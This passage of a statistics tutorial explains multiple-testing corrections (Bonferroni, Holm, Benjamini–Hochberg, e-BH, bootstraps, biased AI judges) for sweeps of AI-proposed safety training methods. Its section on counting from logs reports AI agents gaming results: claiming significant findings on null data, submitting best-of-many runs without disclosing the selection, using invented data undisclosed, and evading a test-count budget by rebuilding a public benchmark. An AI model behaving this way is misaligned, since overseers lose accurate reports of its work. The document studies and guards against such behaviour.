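where $m$ is the number of candidates. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the worked sweep has about 450 null candidates and 2 real ones above the line. The estimated null share is 452/500, or 90.5%, which puts the base rate at 9.5%. The experimenter can then estimate the false share at any cutoff without knowing the power. About 90.5% of 1,000 candidates are null and 5% of those pass at 0.05, which makes 45 of the 109 declared improvements false.

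The estimate of the base rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, even if all 1,000 results are independent. This is precise enough to distinguish a base rate of 10% from zero, but not 1% from zero or from 5%. A higher $\lambda$ excludes more of the interventions that work but leaves fewer p-values to count, so the standard error rises to 6 points at $\lambda = 0.8$.

Both methods assume that the p-values are correct and that failed candidates are exactly null. The table shows their average estimates in the worked sweep when one of these assumptions fails. The pile-up estimate here takes the share of p-values below 0.05, subtracts 5%, and divides by the 59% that would remain if every candidate were real. The true base rate is 10% in every row.

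| What is wrong | Estimate from the pile-up below 0.05 | Storey's estimate, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 9.5% |
| True standard error is 4 points, not 2 | 33% | 7% |
| Incumbent's recorded score is 1 point too low | 24% | 44% |
| Incumbent's recorded score is 1 point too high | 1% | 0% |
| Half of the 900 failed candidates are 4 points worse | 6% | 0% |

Hidden noise gives more null candidates p-values below 0.05, so they look like real improvements. It hardly affects Storey's estimate at $\lambda = 0.5$, because a null candidate is still equally likely to score above or below the incumbent. An error in the incumbent's score is more serious because it shifts every comparison in the same direction. Harmful candidates produce p-values near 1, which inflate Storey's estimate of the null share. In the last row the estimate is 133%, which the experimenter would cap at 100%.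 Microsoft's record, with a third of ideas significantly negative, suggests that harmful candidates often inflate the estimate.

### Variants of one idea

Agents that propose variants of a single idea create a different problem. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods from 21 runs on jailbreaks into eight families and measured how evenly the agents used them. By the second half of a run, diversity had fallen to about 0.4 bits out of a possible 3, roughly what 1.3 equally popular families would give.

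Suppose the 1,000 candidates in the worked sweep are 50 variants each of 20 ideas, and the 100 real ones all come from two of those ideas. Even if an experimenter knew exactly which candidates were real, the estimated success rate for new ideas would have a standard error of nearly 7 points, because it would be based on only 20 ideas. Agents also tend to produce more variants of ideas that are doing well, which makes the base rate higher among candidates than among ideas. To predict how the next set of new ideas will do, an experimenter should count only the first version of each idea.

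### Seeded null candidates

The experimenter can check the p-values by adding candidates known to be null. The simplest is the incumbent, retrained with a new random seed and evaluated like every other candidate. If the p-values are right, about 5% of these *seeded null candidates* will pass at 0.05. If the true standard error is 4 points instead of the assumed 2, about 21% will pass.

The scores of seeded candidates are more informative than the number that pass, because 20 candidates would produce only one pass on average even when nothing is wrong. The standard deviation of 20 scores estimates the noise to within about 16%, which is easily precise enough to detect noise twice as large as expected. Their average also shows whether the incumbent's recorded score was lucky or unlucky, with a standard error of about 0.45 points when the noise is 2 points. In the Anthropic study, where each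 method trained for about 30 minutes, 20 such runs would have taken about ten GPU-hours per model.

An experimenter who knew that the true standard error was 4 points would have to raise the threshold from 3.3 to 6.6 points to bring the number of null candidates that pass back down to 45. Only about 26 real candidates would then pass, so 63% of the declared improvements would still be false.

Retrained incumbents may also understate the noise in ordinary candidates. For example, a new seed might change the result on 10% of the items and a new dataset on 20%, giving standard errors of 1.4 and 2 points. One remedy is to include some placebo candidates, which get the usual amount of training on data unrelated to the behaviour. Placebos are less certain than retrained incumbents to have no true effect, because their training can do harm, but their spread is a better guide to the noise.

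The agents should not see the seeded candidates' scores, or they may start building on one that scored well by chance. Some of the Anthropic agents resubmitted unchanged models, but these can't replace seeded candidates because the agents chose which models to run again.

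## Correcting a finished batch of tests

A sweep is simplest to correct when it ends before anyone decides what to adopt. The experimenter then has all the p-values and needs a rule for setting the cutoff. The rules below take the p-values as given, so they cannot fix a wrong standard error or a badly measured incumbent.

### Bonferroni and Holm

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With $m$ candidates and a FWER limit of $\alpha$, the experimenter accepts every candidate whose p-value is at most $\alpha/m$. If $m_0$ of the candidates are null, then

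$$P(V \ge 1) \le \sum_{i\ \text{null}} P(p_i \le \alpha/m)$$
$$\le m_0\,\alpha/m \le \alpha.$$

The first line is the *union bound*, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. The second line holds because a null candidate's p-value falls at or below any cutoff $c$ with probability at most $c$. Neither step assumes independence, so the limit holds however the results are correlated.

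In the worked sweep, the resulting cutoff of 0.00005 requires a measured improvement of 3.89 standard errors, or 7.8 points. A real candidate passes only if noise adds almost 4 points to its true gain, so about 3 of the 100 real candidates pass.

The guarantee is that at least 95% of sweeps contain no false discovery. Hemerik (2026) points out in *Multiple Testing* that this doesn't give 95% confidence that a sweep which has accepted something is free of false discoveries. In the version of the worked sweep with only 10 real candidates, Bonferroni accepts at least one candidate in about 29% of sweeps, and roughly one in six of those sweeps accepts a null candidate.

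*Holm's procedure* has the same guarantee as the Bonferroni correction and never accepts fewer candidates. It compares the smallest p-value with $\alpha/m$, the next with $\alpha/(m-1)$, then $\alpha/(m-2)$, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. The looser cutoffs are safe because, by the union bound over the $m_0$ null candidates, all the null p-values are above $\alpha/m_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. In that case, Holm accepts no null candidates. When it tests the first one, it has accepted only real candidates, so at least $m_0$ candidates remain and the cutoff is at most $\alpha/m_0$.

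Holm's method gains little over Bonferroni's unless a large share of the candidates pass. After three acceptances in the worked sweep, Holm's cutoff is only 0.3% higher than Bonferroni's. Hemerik tested 279 possible predictors of house prices in Ames, Iowa, and Bonferroni accepted 36. Holm then raised the cutoff from 0.00018 to 0.00021, but the next p-value was 0.00024, so it accepted the same 36.

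Bonferroni has the advantage of extending directly to confidence intervals. If each of 1,000 intervals has 99.995% confidence, all of them contain their true values at least 95% of the time. In the worked sweep, such an interval extends 8.1 points either side of the measured improvement, compared with 3.9 for an ordinary 95% interval.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, defined the FDR and proved that a simple procedure limits it. The experimenter chooses a limit $q$, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $qk/m$. The experimenter then accepts the $k$ candidates with the smallest p-values. The statistician Eklund had already used this procedure in the early 1960s, according to *Asymptotic Results on Adaptive False Discovery Rate Controlling Procedures*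 (2010).

Suppose ten candidates have p-values of 0.34, 0.046, 0.001, 0.62, 0.024, 0.89, 0.0054, 0.058, 0.13 and 0.041. With $q$ = 10%, the line rises by 0.01 at each rank.

| Rank $k$ | p-value | Line $qk/m$ | At or below the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.0054 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.05 | yes |
| 6 | 0.058 | 0.06 | yes |
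| 7 | 0.13 | 0.07 | no |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.08 | no |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.09 | no |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.10 | no |

The sixth p-value is the last one at or below the line, so the experimenter accepts the first six candidates. These include the fourth, even though its p-value is slightly above the line. Statisticians call this a *step-up* rule because it starts from the largest p-value and works back until one is at or below the line. With a 5% FWER limit on the same list, Bonferroni accepts one candidate and Holm accepts two.

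The line comes from a rough estimate of the false share. At a cutoff $t$, at most about $mt$ null candidates pass by chance, so if $k$ candidates pass in total, the false share is at most about $mt/k$. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their rule accepts as many candidates as possible while keeping this estimate at or below $q$.

To turn the estimate into a guarantee, consider one null candidate and hold all the other p-values fixed. Let $k$ be the number of candidates the procedure would accept if this one had a p-value of zero. The procedure accepts the candidate exactly when its real p-value is at most $qk/m$, and it then accepts $k$ candidates altogether. If the tests are independent, this happens with probability at most $qk/m$. Each time it does, the candidate adds $1/k$ to the false discovery proportion. Its average contribution is therefore at most

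$$\frac{qk}{m} \times \frac{1}{k} = \frac{q}{m},$$

whatever $k$ is. Adding up the $m_0$ null candidates gives an FDR of at most $q\,m_0/m$, or $q$ times the null share. The bound is exact when null p-values are uniform between 0 and 1. Correlated results need separate treatment, since *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026) gives cases where the bound breaks.

In the worked sweep, $q$ = 10% gives the 0.0022 cutoff used earlier (2.85 standard errors), which accepts about 20 real candidates and 2 null ones. The FDR is 9%, which is the 10% limit times the 90% share of candidates that are null.

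Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The trial's report said that one treatment substantially lowered deaths in hospital, with a p-value of 0.0095, but this was one of 15 comparisons of cardiac and other events. Three of the 15 were significant under Bonferroni at 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% added a fourth, the reduction in deaths. In their simulations, the gain in power over Bonferroni was greatest when there were many real effects. With 32 real effects of varying size and no nulls, power was 42% under Bonferroni and 65% under Benjamini–Hochberg.

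FDR control still loses real findings compared with no control. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents looked for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as topics on which a model stops hedging. When the agents relied on their own judgement, at least 40% of the patterns they reported were false, and for some methods nearly all were. A procedure related to Benjamini–Hochberg lowered the FDR to around its 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries. Part of that loss probably came from using half the queries for the tests.

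### The price in benchmark items

An experimenter can recover the lost power by using more items. If the candidate and the incumbent differ on a share $d$ of the items and the true gain is $\Delta$, the number of items needed for 80% power is

$$n = \frac{d\,(z + 0.84)^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $z$ is the cutoff in standard errors. The 0.84 is the margin by which the true gain must exceed the cutoff for noise to leave it above the cutoff four times in five. The table uses the worked sweep's values, $d$ = 20% and a gain of 4 points.

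| Procedure | Cutoff on the p-value | Items for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 0.05 | 0.05 | 770 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, base rate 10% | 0.0088 | 1,290 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, base rate 1% | 0.0009 | 1,970 |
| Bonferroni at 5%, 10 candidates | 0.005 | 1,460 |
| Bonferroni at 5%, 1,000 candidates | 0.00005 | 2,800 |
| Bonferroni at 5%, 1,000,000 candidates | 0.00000005 | 4,800 |

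Testing a thousand times as many candidates therefore requires only 1.7 times as many items per candidate. The chance that noise exceeds $z$ standard errors falls roughly as $e^{-z^2/2}$, so $z^2$ only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds about 650 items to the benchmark. The total number of item evaluations still grows a little faster than the number of candidates, because every candidate needs the longer benchmark.

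The number of benchmark items Benjamini–Hochberg needs depends on the base rate, not the number of candidates. At a base rate of 10%, it needs about 1,290 items whether the sweep has a thousand candidates or a million. Its cutoff here is looser than the 0.0022 in the original sweep because more real candidates pass on the longer benchmark.

The size of the gain matters more than the choice of procedure. Halving the gain to 2 points quadruples every figure in the table, if the models still disagree on 20% of the items. Many safety benchmarks are far too short to detect gains this small. On a typical 200-item benchmark from the Anthropic study, a Bonferroni correction for 150 methods requires a measured gain of about 11 points, and the true gain must be more than 13 points for the test to have 80% power. The best methods in that study would easily pass, but a lead of a few points over the next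 method on the leaderboard would not.

### Using prior information

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the FDR to $q$ times the null share, so it is stricter than necessary when many candidates are real. *Adaptive* versions estimate the null share from the p-values and run the procedure at $q$ divided by that estimate. In the worked sweep, this raises the level from 10% to about 11% and finds 21 real candidates instead of 20. If half of the 1,000 candidates were real, it would find about 360 of them instead of 269. False discoveries would rise from 14 to about 40, which is 10% of all discoveries and still within the target.

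An adaptive procedure relies on an estimate of the null share, which can be badly wrong. When the incumbent's score is one point too low and the estimated null share falls to 56% as a result, the procedure loosens its cutoff even though the p-values are already too small. If the base rate of real improvements is near 10%, one extra discovery isn't worth that risk. The risk may be worth taking in a sweep with many real improvements, provided that retrained copies of the incumbent give the p-values expected under the null.

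*Weighting* uses what the experimenter knew before the sweep. *Weighted Hypothesis Testing* (Wasserman and Roeder, 2006) describes dividing each p-value by a weight before applying the correction, so that a candidate with a weight of 3 has a cutoff three times as high. The weights must average one. The cutoffs then still add up to $\alpha$, so the union bound works as before. The same weighting also preserves the FDR guarantee of Benjamini–Hochberg under independence.

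Suppose that before running the worked sweep, the experimenter gives a weight of 3 to 200 candidates supported by earlier research and a weight of 0.5 to the other 800. If the group of 200 contains 60 of the 100 real candidates, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% finds about 28 real improvements, compared with 20 without weights. If the earlier research was no better than chance, so that the group contains only 20 of the real candidates, the weighted procedure finds about 16. The FDR stays below 10% in both cases.

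Wasserman and Roeder found that the risk is smallest when a few candidates have large weights and the rest have weights close to one. If ten candidates in the worked sweep have a weight of 20, the power under Bonferroni to detect each real effect rises from 2.9% to 14% among those ten and falls to 2.6% among the other 990. *Optimal Multiple Testing Under a Gaussian Prior on the Effect Sizes* (2015) calculates that perfectly chosen weights increase power by at least half for many effect sizes and up to fourfold in the best cases, though the weights used in practice will achieve less.

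Agents could supply the weights by predicting each candidate's chance of success. The experimenter would have to record those predictions before the agent sees any score on the same items. Otherwise, the agent could raise the weight of whichever candidate had already scored well by chance.

### What counts as the family

Every procedure above requires the number of tests, $m$. This count should include every comparison whose score could have led the experimenter to select the candidate being tested. It should include runs that an agent discarded because they scored poorly, but not runs that crashed before producing a score or methods that a monitor blocked before training.

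Leaving out obvious failures makes the Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff too lenient. If an agent deletes the 500 lowest-scoring candidates from the worked sweep before applying the procedure at 10%, the procedure corrects for only the remaining 500. The cutoff rises from 0.0022 to about 0.0085, and about 35 real and 8 null candidates pass. Nulls make up 18% of the candidates that pass, twice their share with the full list.

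Hyperparameter variants raise the error rates more. Suppose the agent tries ten settings of each candidate and reports only the best, so that 10,000 comparisons are corrected as if they were 1,000. Assume that the settings have independent noise and that all ten versions of a real candidate are equally good. Bonferroni's FWER is then 36% instead of the intended 5%. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% FDR target accepts about 400 candidates, of which 300 are null.

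The experimenter can keep the variants and still get a valid answer by multiplying each candidate's best p-value by ten (a Bonferroni correction within the candidate) and then applying Benjamini–Hochberg to the 1,000 results. About 74 real candidates and 7 null ones then pass. The extra runs help because each real candidate has ten chances to show its effect, though the gain would be smaller in practice because variants share much of their noise.

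With several safety metrics, the number of tests depends on how the experimenter combines them. If a gain on any one of four metrics is enough, a sweep of 1,000 candidates has 4,000 tests. If a candidate must improve on all four, the largest of its four p-values is the only one used in the correction, and the number of tests stays at 1,000. A combined score fixed in advance, such as the geometric mean in the Anthropic study, also needs only one test per candidate.

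When several agents compete on one leaderboard, their tests belong to one family, because the winner is selected from all their attempts. Sweeps for different behaviours can be separate families if each leads to its own decision. But with ten independent sweeps, each with a 5% FWER limit, the chance of at least one false discovery can reach 40%. Someone who reports only the most impressive of the ten should correct for the tests in all of them.

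Dividing tests into families can change which results pass. Benjamini and Hochberg split the 40 comparisons in their example trial into four families, one of which had 15 comparisons, including deaths. In a single family of 40, the reduction in deaths would have passed only if there had been at least four more small p-values among the other three families. An experimenter who divides the tests after seeing the results can therefore often choose what to conclude.

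Overcounting tests is safe, but it reduces the number of real candidates found. If the experimenter enters 2,000 tests instead of 1,000 in the worked sweep, Benjamini–Hochberg finds about 10 real candidates instead of 20. For this reason, Madras and colleagues designed a procedure that uses the number of hypotheses actually tested but requires limits on what the searching agent may see.

### Counting from logs

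Agents' accounts of how many tests they ran are unreliable. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four frontier agents simulated data with no effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Some applied multiple-testing corrections, but these didn't restore the intended error rate because the agents had chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

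*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an assistant for product tests that sometimes recommended removing the days with unfavourable readings. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics and time windows. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a case where agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset, mentioning the selection briefly or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained after a correction for selection that went beyond the task's rules.

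In both cases the evidence was in the transcripts. Automated research has this advantage over human research because software can record each run as it happens, while a person's abandoned analyses often leave no trace. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) required automated research systems to log the plan, code and scores of every trial. It inspected one system's code and logs and found a run that had used only part of the test data and another that had used invented data, neither of which the finished papers disclosed. Logs can also clear an agent. The reviewers in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) read every model call and all the committed code, and found no hidden experiments.

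*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 67% of 24 autonomous research systems disclosed both the number of attempts and the rule for selecting among them. Sargsyan goes further by building the count into the software, so that a program cannot obtain a test result without updating the error budget. This works only if the agent has no other way to score a candidate. Sargsyan notes that an agent can rebuild a public benchmark from a software library without opening any protected file, and the count would miss any evaluation run on that copy.

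When no reliable count of the tests exists, Gunsilius and colleagues propose rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data and measuring how much more often it selects the same analysis when the result looks favourable. Multiplying the reported p-value by that ratio corrects for the selection. GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still had a ratio of 2.42, which would turn a p-value of 0.03 into 0.07. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The method suits data analysis, where a rerun takes little compute, better than a sweep that has to retrain hundreds of models for each rerun.

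## When the test results are correlated

The previous section's proof of the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee assumed independent tests, but sweep results are never fully independent. Bonferroni and Holm keep their guarantees under any correlation, but they are stricter than necessary when the candidates' scores rise and fall together.

### Where the correlation comes from

In a typical sweep, all candidates answer the same benchmark items, and the experimenter compares each with the same measured score for the incumbent. Often one AI judge grades every answer, and many candidates are variants of a single idea.

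A paired comparison cancels the general difficulty of the items and the effect of a judge that is equally strict with every model, but it doesn't cancel the incumbent's luck. If the incumbent happened to give unusually bad answers in its evaluation, all 1,000 candidates look better than they are. Pairing also doesn't remove the correlation between similar candidates. If 50 candidates train on slightly different versions of one dataset, they will change many of the same answers, and a chance improvement in one will probably appear in most of the others.

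### One incumbent score behind every comparison

In the worked sweep, each comparison has a standard error of 2 points. Suppose the candidate's and incumbent's scores contribute equally to that noise, so each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Any two comparisons then have a correlation of 0.5, because half the variance in each comes from the same incumbent score.

The table shows what happens when the incumbent's measured failure rate is accurate and when it is off by one or two of its own standard errors. The last column uses a 10% FDR limit.

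| Incumbent's measured failure rate | Null candidates passing at 0.05 | Real candidates passing at 0.05 | Accepted by Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 points too low | 0.4 | 31 | usually none |
| Accurate | 9 | 69 | a few, nearly all real |
| 1.4 points too high | 83 | 93 | 64 real, 6 null |
| 2.8 points too high | 335 | 99 | 99 real, 266 null |

An average of 45 null candidates per sweep still pass at 0.05, as with independent results, but most sweeps have far fewer and a few have hundreds. Clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group have the same problem. According to the review *The use of complex clinical trials*, sharing a control group lowers the chance of at least one false positive and raises the chance of two or more, while the expected number stays the same.

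In the bottom row, 73% of the accepted candidates are null, although the FDR, which is an average over sweeps, is still below 10%. The incumbent's score has an error at least this large in about one sweep in 44. Such an error would be detectable, because 434 of the 1,000 candidates would pass at 0.05 and retrained copies of the incumbent would also seem to beat the original.

Measuring the incumbent more accurately is an efficient remedy because it improves the comparison with every candidate. If the noise in the incumbent's score comes from randomly sampled answers, averaging ten evaluations cuts the correlation from 0.5 to 0.09 and adds less than 1% to the compute needed to evaluate the sweep. An incumbent score two standard errors too high then produces about 123 false positives at the 0.05 level instead of 335.

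### When Benjamini–Hochberg still works

In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate under *positive regression dependence*. Roughly, this condition requires that a higher score for one null candidate never makes high scores for the other candidates less likely. For normally distributed scores and one-sided tests, it holds if no null candidate's score is negatively correlated with any other score. The real candidates' scores can be correlated with each other in any way.

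Benjamini and Yekutieli list comparisons of many treatments with a single control among the cases the guarantee covers. A sweep that compares every candidate with one incumbent has the same structure, so the guarantee still holds, although the shared incumbent score makes the results more variable.

The theorem may not apply when test results are negatively correlated. This can happen on a benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless requests, where one candidate refuses more often than another. A sample with more harmful requests raises the first candidate's score and lowers the second's. Comparing both with the same incumbent raises the correlation, but not necessarily above zero. The theorem also doesn't cover comparisons of every candidate with every other candidate, as on a leaderboard, although the procedure still controlled the FDR there in the simulations that Benjamini and Yekutieli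 cite.

For experimenters who cannot rule out such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that a stricter version works under any dependence. It runs the same procedure with $q$ divided by

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{m},$$

which is about 7.5 for 1,000 tests. A 10% limit becomes 1.3%, and the number of real improvements found in the worked sweep falls from about 20 to about 2. Bonferroni, with a 5% FWER limit, finds 3. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure has the looser cutoff only when at least four candidates pass.

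Wang (2022) points out in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* that the factor of 7.5 can't be reduced without further assumptions. But it is only necessary under a very unusual kind of dependence. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the worst case for a closely related test "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice". For one-sided comparisons with a single incumbent, ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice, provided the incumbent is measured well.

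### Resampling the items

Correlation can also reduce how strict a correction needs to be. If 1,000 candidates were near-copies, the luckiest would not be much luckier than the average, so correcting for 1,000 separate chances would be excessive. A *max-statistic bootstrap* estimates how large the highest score is likely to be by chance, given the correlation in the data. Westfall and Young described the method in a 1993 book, and Romano and Wolf later developed a version with weaker assumptions.

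The experimenter starts with a table that has one row per item and one column per candidate, where each entry is the candidate's result minus the incumbent's. A program draws 500 rows at random, with replacement, and uses the same rows for every candidate. It then calculates how many standard errors each candidate's average has moved from its value in the full table. These movements are noise, with the same correlations as the noise in the real scores. The program records the largest of the 1,000 movements and repeats the process several thousand times. The cutoff is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. As in Holm's procedure, the experimenter can then set aside the accepted candidates and recalculate the cutoff for the rest.

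In the worked sweep, the FWER limit is always 5%. With a correlation of 0.5 between test results, the cutoff falls from Bonferroni's 3.9 standard errors to about 3.5, which raises the average number of real improvements found from 3 to 6. With a correlation of 0.9, the cutoff falls to 2.6 and the average rises to 28.

The gain from accounting for correlation is small when there are few tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe a study that compared six groups of mice with one control group. Westfall and Young's method found three significant differences, and Holm's procedure finds the same three from the published p-values.

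Several recent studies of language models use bootstraps of this kind. *Third Eye* (2026), a study of models that improve themselves, applies the same draw of items to all checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that share a test set. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give each item a random weight instead of drawing items, and use the same weights for every system. They prove that this works when the number of systems stays fixed and the number of items grows. A sweep with 1,000 candidates and 500 items does not fit these conditions well, and the bootstrap must then estimate a very rare event from limited data.

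*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) is more cautious because it has only 16 independent groups of words to resample for its 24 comparisons. It calculates both a bootstrap cutoff and a Bonferroni cutoff and uses the larger. This protects against a bootstrap cutoff that is too low, but loses any power the bootstrap would have gained over Bonferroni.

A bootstrap measures variation only from what it resamples. *Third Eye* scores each checkpoint by averaging three generated continuations, and its intervals treat those three as fixed. An item bootstrap in a safety sweep would likewise leave out the variation between training runs if each candidate is trained only once.

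### E-values

Experimenters can also handle arbitrary dependence by replacing p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the candidate is null. One can think of it as the amount a gambler ends up with after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis, at odds that are fair or worse if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence of a real improvement. Experimenters can keep updating such a bet as data arrive, which helps when they want to stop a test early.

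*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced *e-BH*, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. The experimenter sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $m/(qk)$, and accepts the top $k$ candidates. With ten candidates and $q$ = 10%, the thresholds are 100, 50, 33, 25, 20 and so on. If the five largest e-values are 130, 60, 30, 27 and 8, the rule accepts four candidates, because the fourth e-value is above 25. As with Benjamini–Hochberg, the third candidate is accepted even though its e-value is below its own threshold.

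The proof is short and needs no assumption about dependence. If the rule accepts $R$ candidates, each accepted candidate has an e-value $E_i$ of at least $m/(qR)$, so $1/R$ is at most $qE_i/m$. Each accepted null candidate adds $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion. Therefore

$$\text{FDR} \le \sum_{i\ \text{null}} \frac{q\,\mathbb{E}[E_i]}{m} \le \frac{q\,m_0}{m}.$$

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the terms are correlated.

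Large e-values are hard to get. A standard formula converts a p-value $p$ into the e-value $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where the experimenter picks $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With $\kappa$ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of only about 16. Benjamini–Hochberg accepted six of the ten candidates in the previous section's list, but e-BH accepts none after this conversion, since even the largest e-value is far below 100.

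Experimenters can do better by building an e-value for the effect they expect. In the worked sweep, real improvements average 2 standard errors, and $e^{2z-2}$ is a valid e-value for a candidate that measures $z$ standard errors better than the incumbent. Even so, accepting a single candidate out of 1,000 requires an e-value of 10,000, or a measured gain of 11 points. The table compares the average number of real improvements found with each approach. For 2,000 items, where real improvements average 4 standard errors, the e-value is $e^{4z-8}$.

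| Procedure | Dependence allowed | Found with 500 items | Found with 2,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% FDR | positive regression dependence | 20 | 95 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% FDR | any | 2 | 83 |
| e-BH, 10% FDR | any | 0 | 78 |
| Bonferroni, 5% FWER | any | 3 | 54 |
| Max-statistic bootstrap, 5% FWER | any, with enough items | 6 | 68 |

The bootstrap row uses a correlation of 0.5, and the other rows assume independent results. With 500 items, procedures that protect against every possible dependence find almost nothing. With 2,000 items, this protection makes the FDR procedures find 12 to 17 fewer of the 95 real improvements.

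*Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often achieves an FDR far below its target and proposes a way to recover some of the lost power. The loss comes from the e-values people usually use rather than from the rule itself, since both Benjamini–Hochberg and Benjamini–Yekutieli are special cases of e-BH (*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, 2025).

### Testing what agents claim to find

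E-BH is more practical when effects are strong and hypotheses are few, as in the Google DeepMind study by Madras and colleagues, where AI agents searched for patterns in other models' behaviour. The agents looked for dishes whose recipes a model makes longer in French than in English, or prompts for which an image model mostly draws right-handed people. Nobody can specify beforehand how hypotheses like these overlap, so a method that allows any dependence between them is attractive.

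Madras and colleagues applied e-BH to five ways of prompting an agent to search, and checked each reported pattern with 100 new queries. E-BH lowered the FDR from between 40% and 95% to around 10%, but it also reduced the number of true discoveries by 36%. On the image tasks, some methods stayed above the FDR limit, possibly because the agents had written hypotheses that were hard to test properly.

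Part of the lost power comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If the budget allows 100 hypotheses but the agent tests only 20, e-BH still requires e-values five times as large as it would for 20. The agent can't use the smaller number because when it stops proposing hypotheses may depend on earlier results.

The study's own method, DISCO, restricts what the agent learns so that the method can use the smaller number. The agent proposes a hypothesis, tests it on a small batch of queries, and multiplies the resulting e-value into a running total. It may test the same hypothesis again later, unless it has already used three batches or the total has reached 50. In the main version, the agent choosing what to test next sees only which broad range each total falls in. Madras and colleagues calculate how much these restrictions could inflate the FDR and adjust the final e-BH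 limit to compensate.

DISCO made about 7 true discoveries per run on both text and image tasks. A similar method that had to fix the number of hypotheses in advance made a little over 4, and the best of the five original methods made about 3 with e-BH and 4 without it. DISCO therefore made more true discoveries than agents with no error control, probably in part because it uses few queries on hypotheses with poor early results. Its measured FDR was about 1% or lower, so it may be possible to increase its power further.

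A cruder rule accepted any hypothesis whose e-value reached 10, regardless of how many the agent had tested, and did about as well on these tasks. But it exceeded the FDR limit in simulations where true patterns were rare, and experimenters seldom know beforehand how rare they are.

### Errors that AI judges share

An AI judge that makes random mistakes adds noise to each comparison. Grading more items reduces this noise, and a p-value calculated from the graded items already includes it. But a bias in the judge can favour many candidates at once, and grading more items does not reduce it.

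Suppose the incumbent fails on 20% of items. The judge catches 85% of failures and wrongly marks 5% of safe answers as failures, so it reports a failure rate of 21%. A candidate trained to sound cautious also fails on 20% of items, but the judge catches only 65% of its failures because of the cautious wording. The reported rate drops to 17%, so this null candidate appears 4 percentage points better.

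If 300 of the 900 null candidates in the worked sweep have this advantage, their scores look exactly like those of the real improvements. Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% then accepts about 48 real candidates and 157 null ones, so 77% of the accepted candidates are false. Benjamini–Yekutieli and e-BH would not help, since they guard against correlation between p-values and these p-values are simply wrong. (If human graders fell for the cautious wording too, the problem would be a gap between the metric and the target.)

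Adding more judges helps less than one might hope, and asking the same judge repeatedly helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes from small Qwen3 models and about 0.7 between those from the stronger MiniMax.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people per item. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine models agreed on an item from the main dataset, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost always have been right. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent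 one.

The strongest models also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses is better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56 on a general benchmark and 0.60 on a safety dataset, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of weaker open-weight models were less correlated with those of the frontier models. Adding five of these weaker models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges on the general benchmark to 3.8, but the majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier models alone.

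An experimenter who uses a panel should therefore count each item as one observation, however many judges grade it. In one test by Hossain and colleagues, ten judges each graded 100 pairs of responses. Treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a significant result in 79% of resampled panels, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

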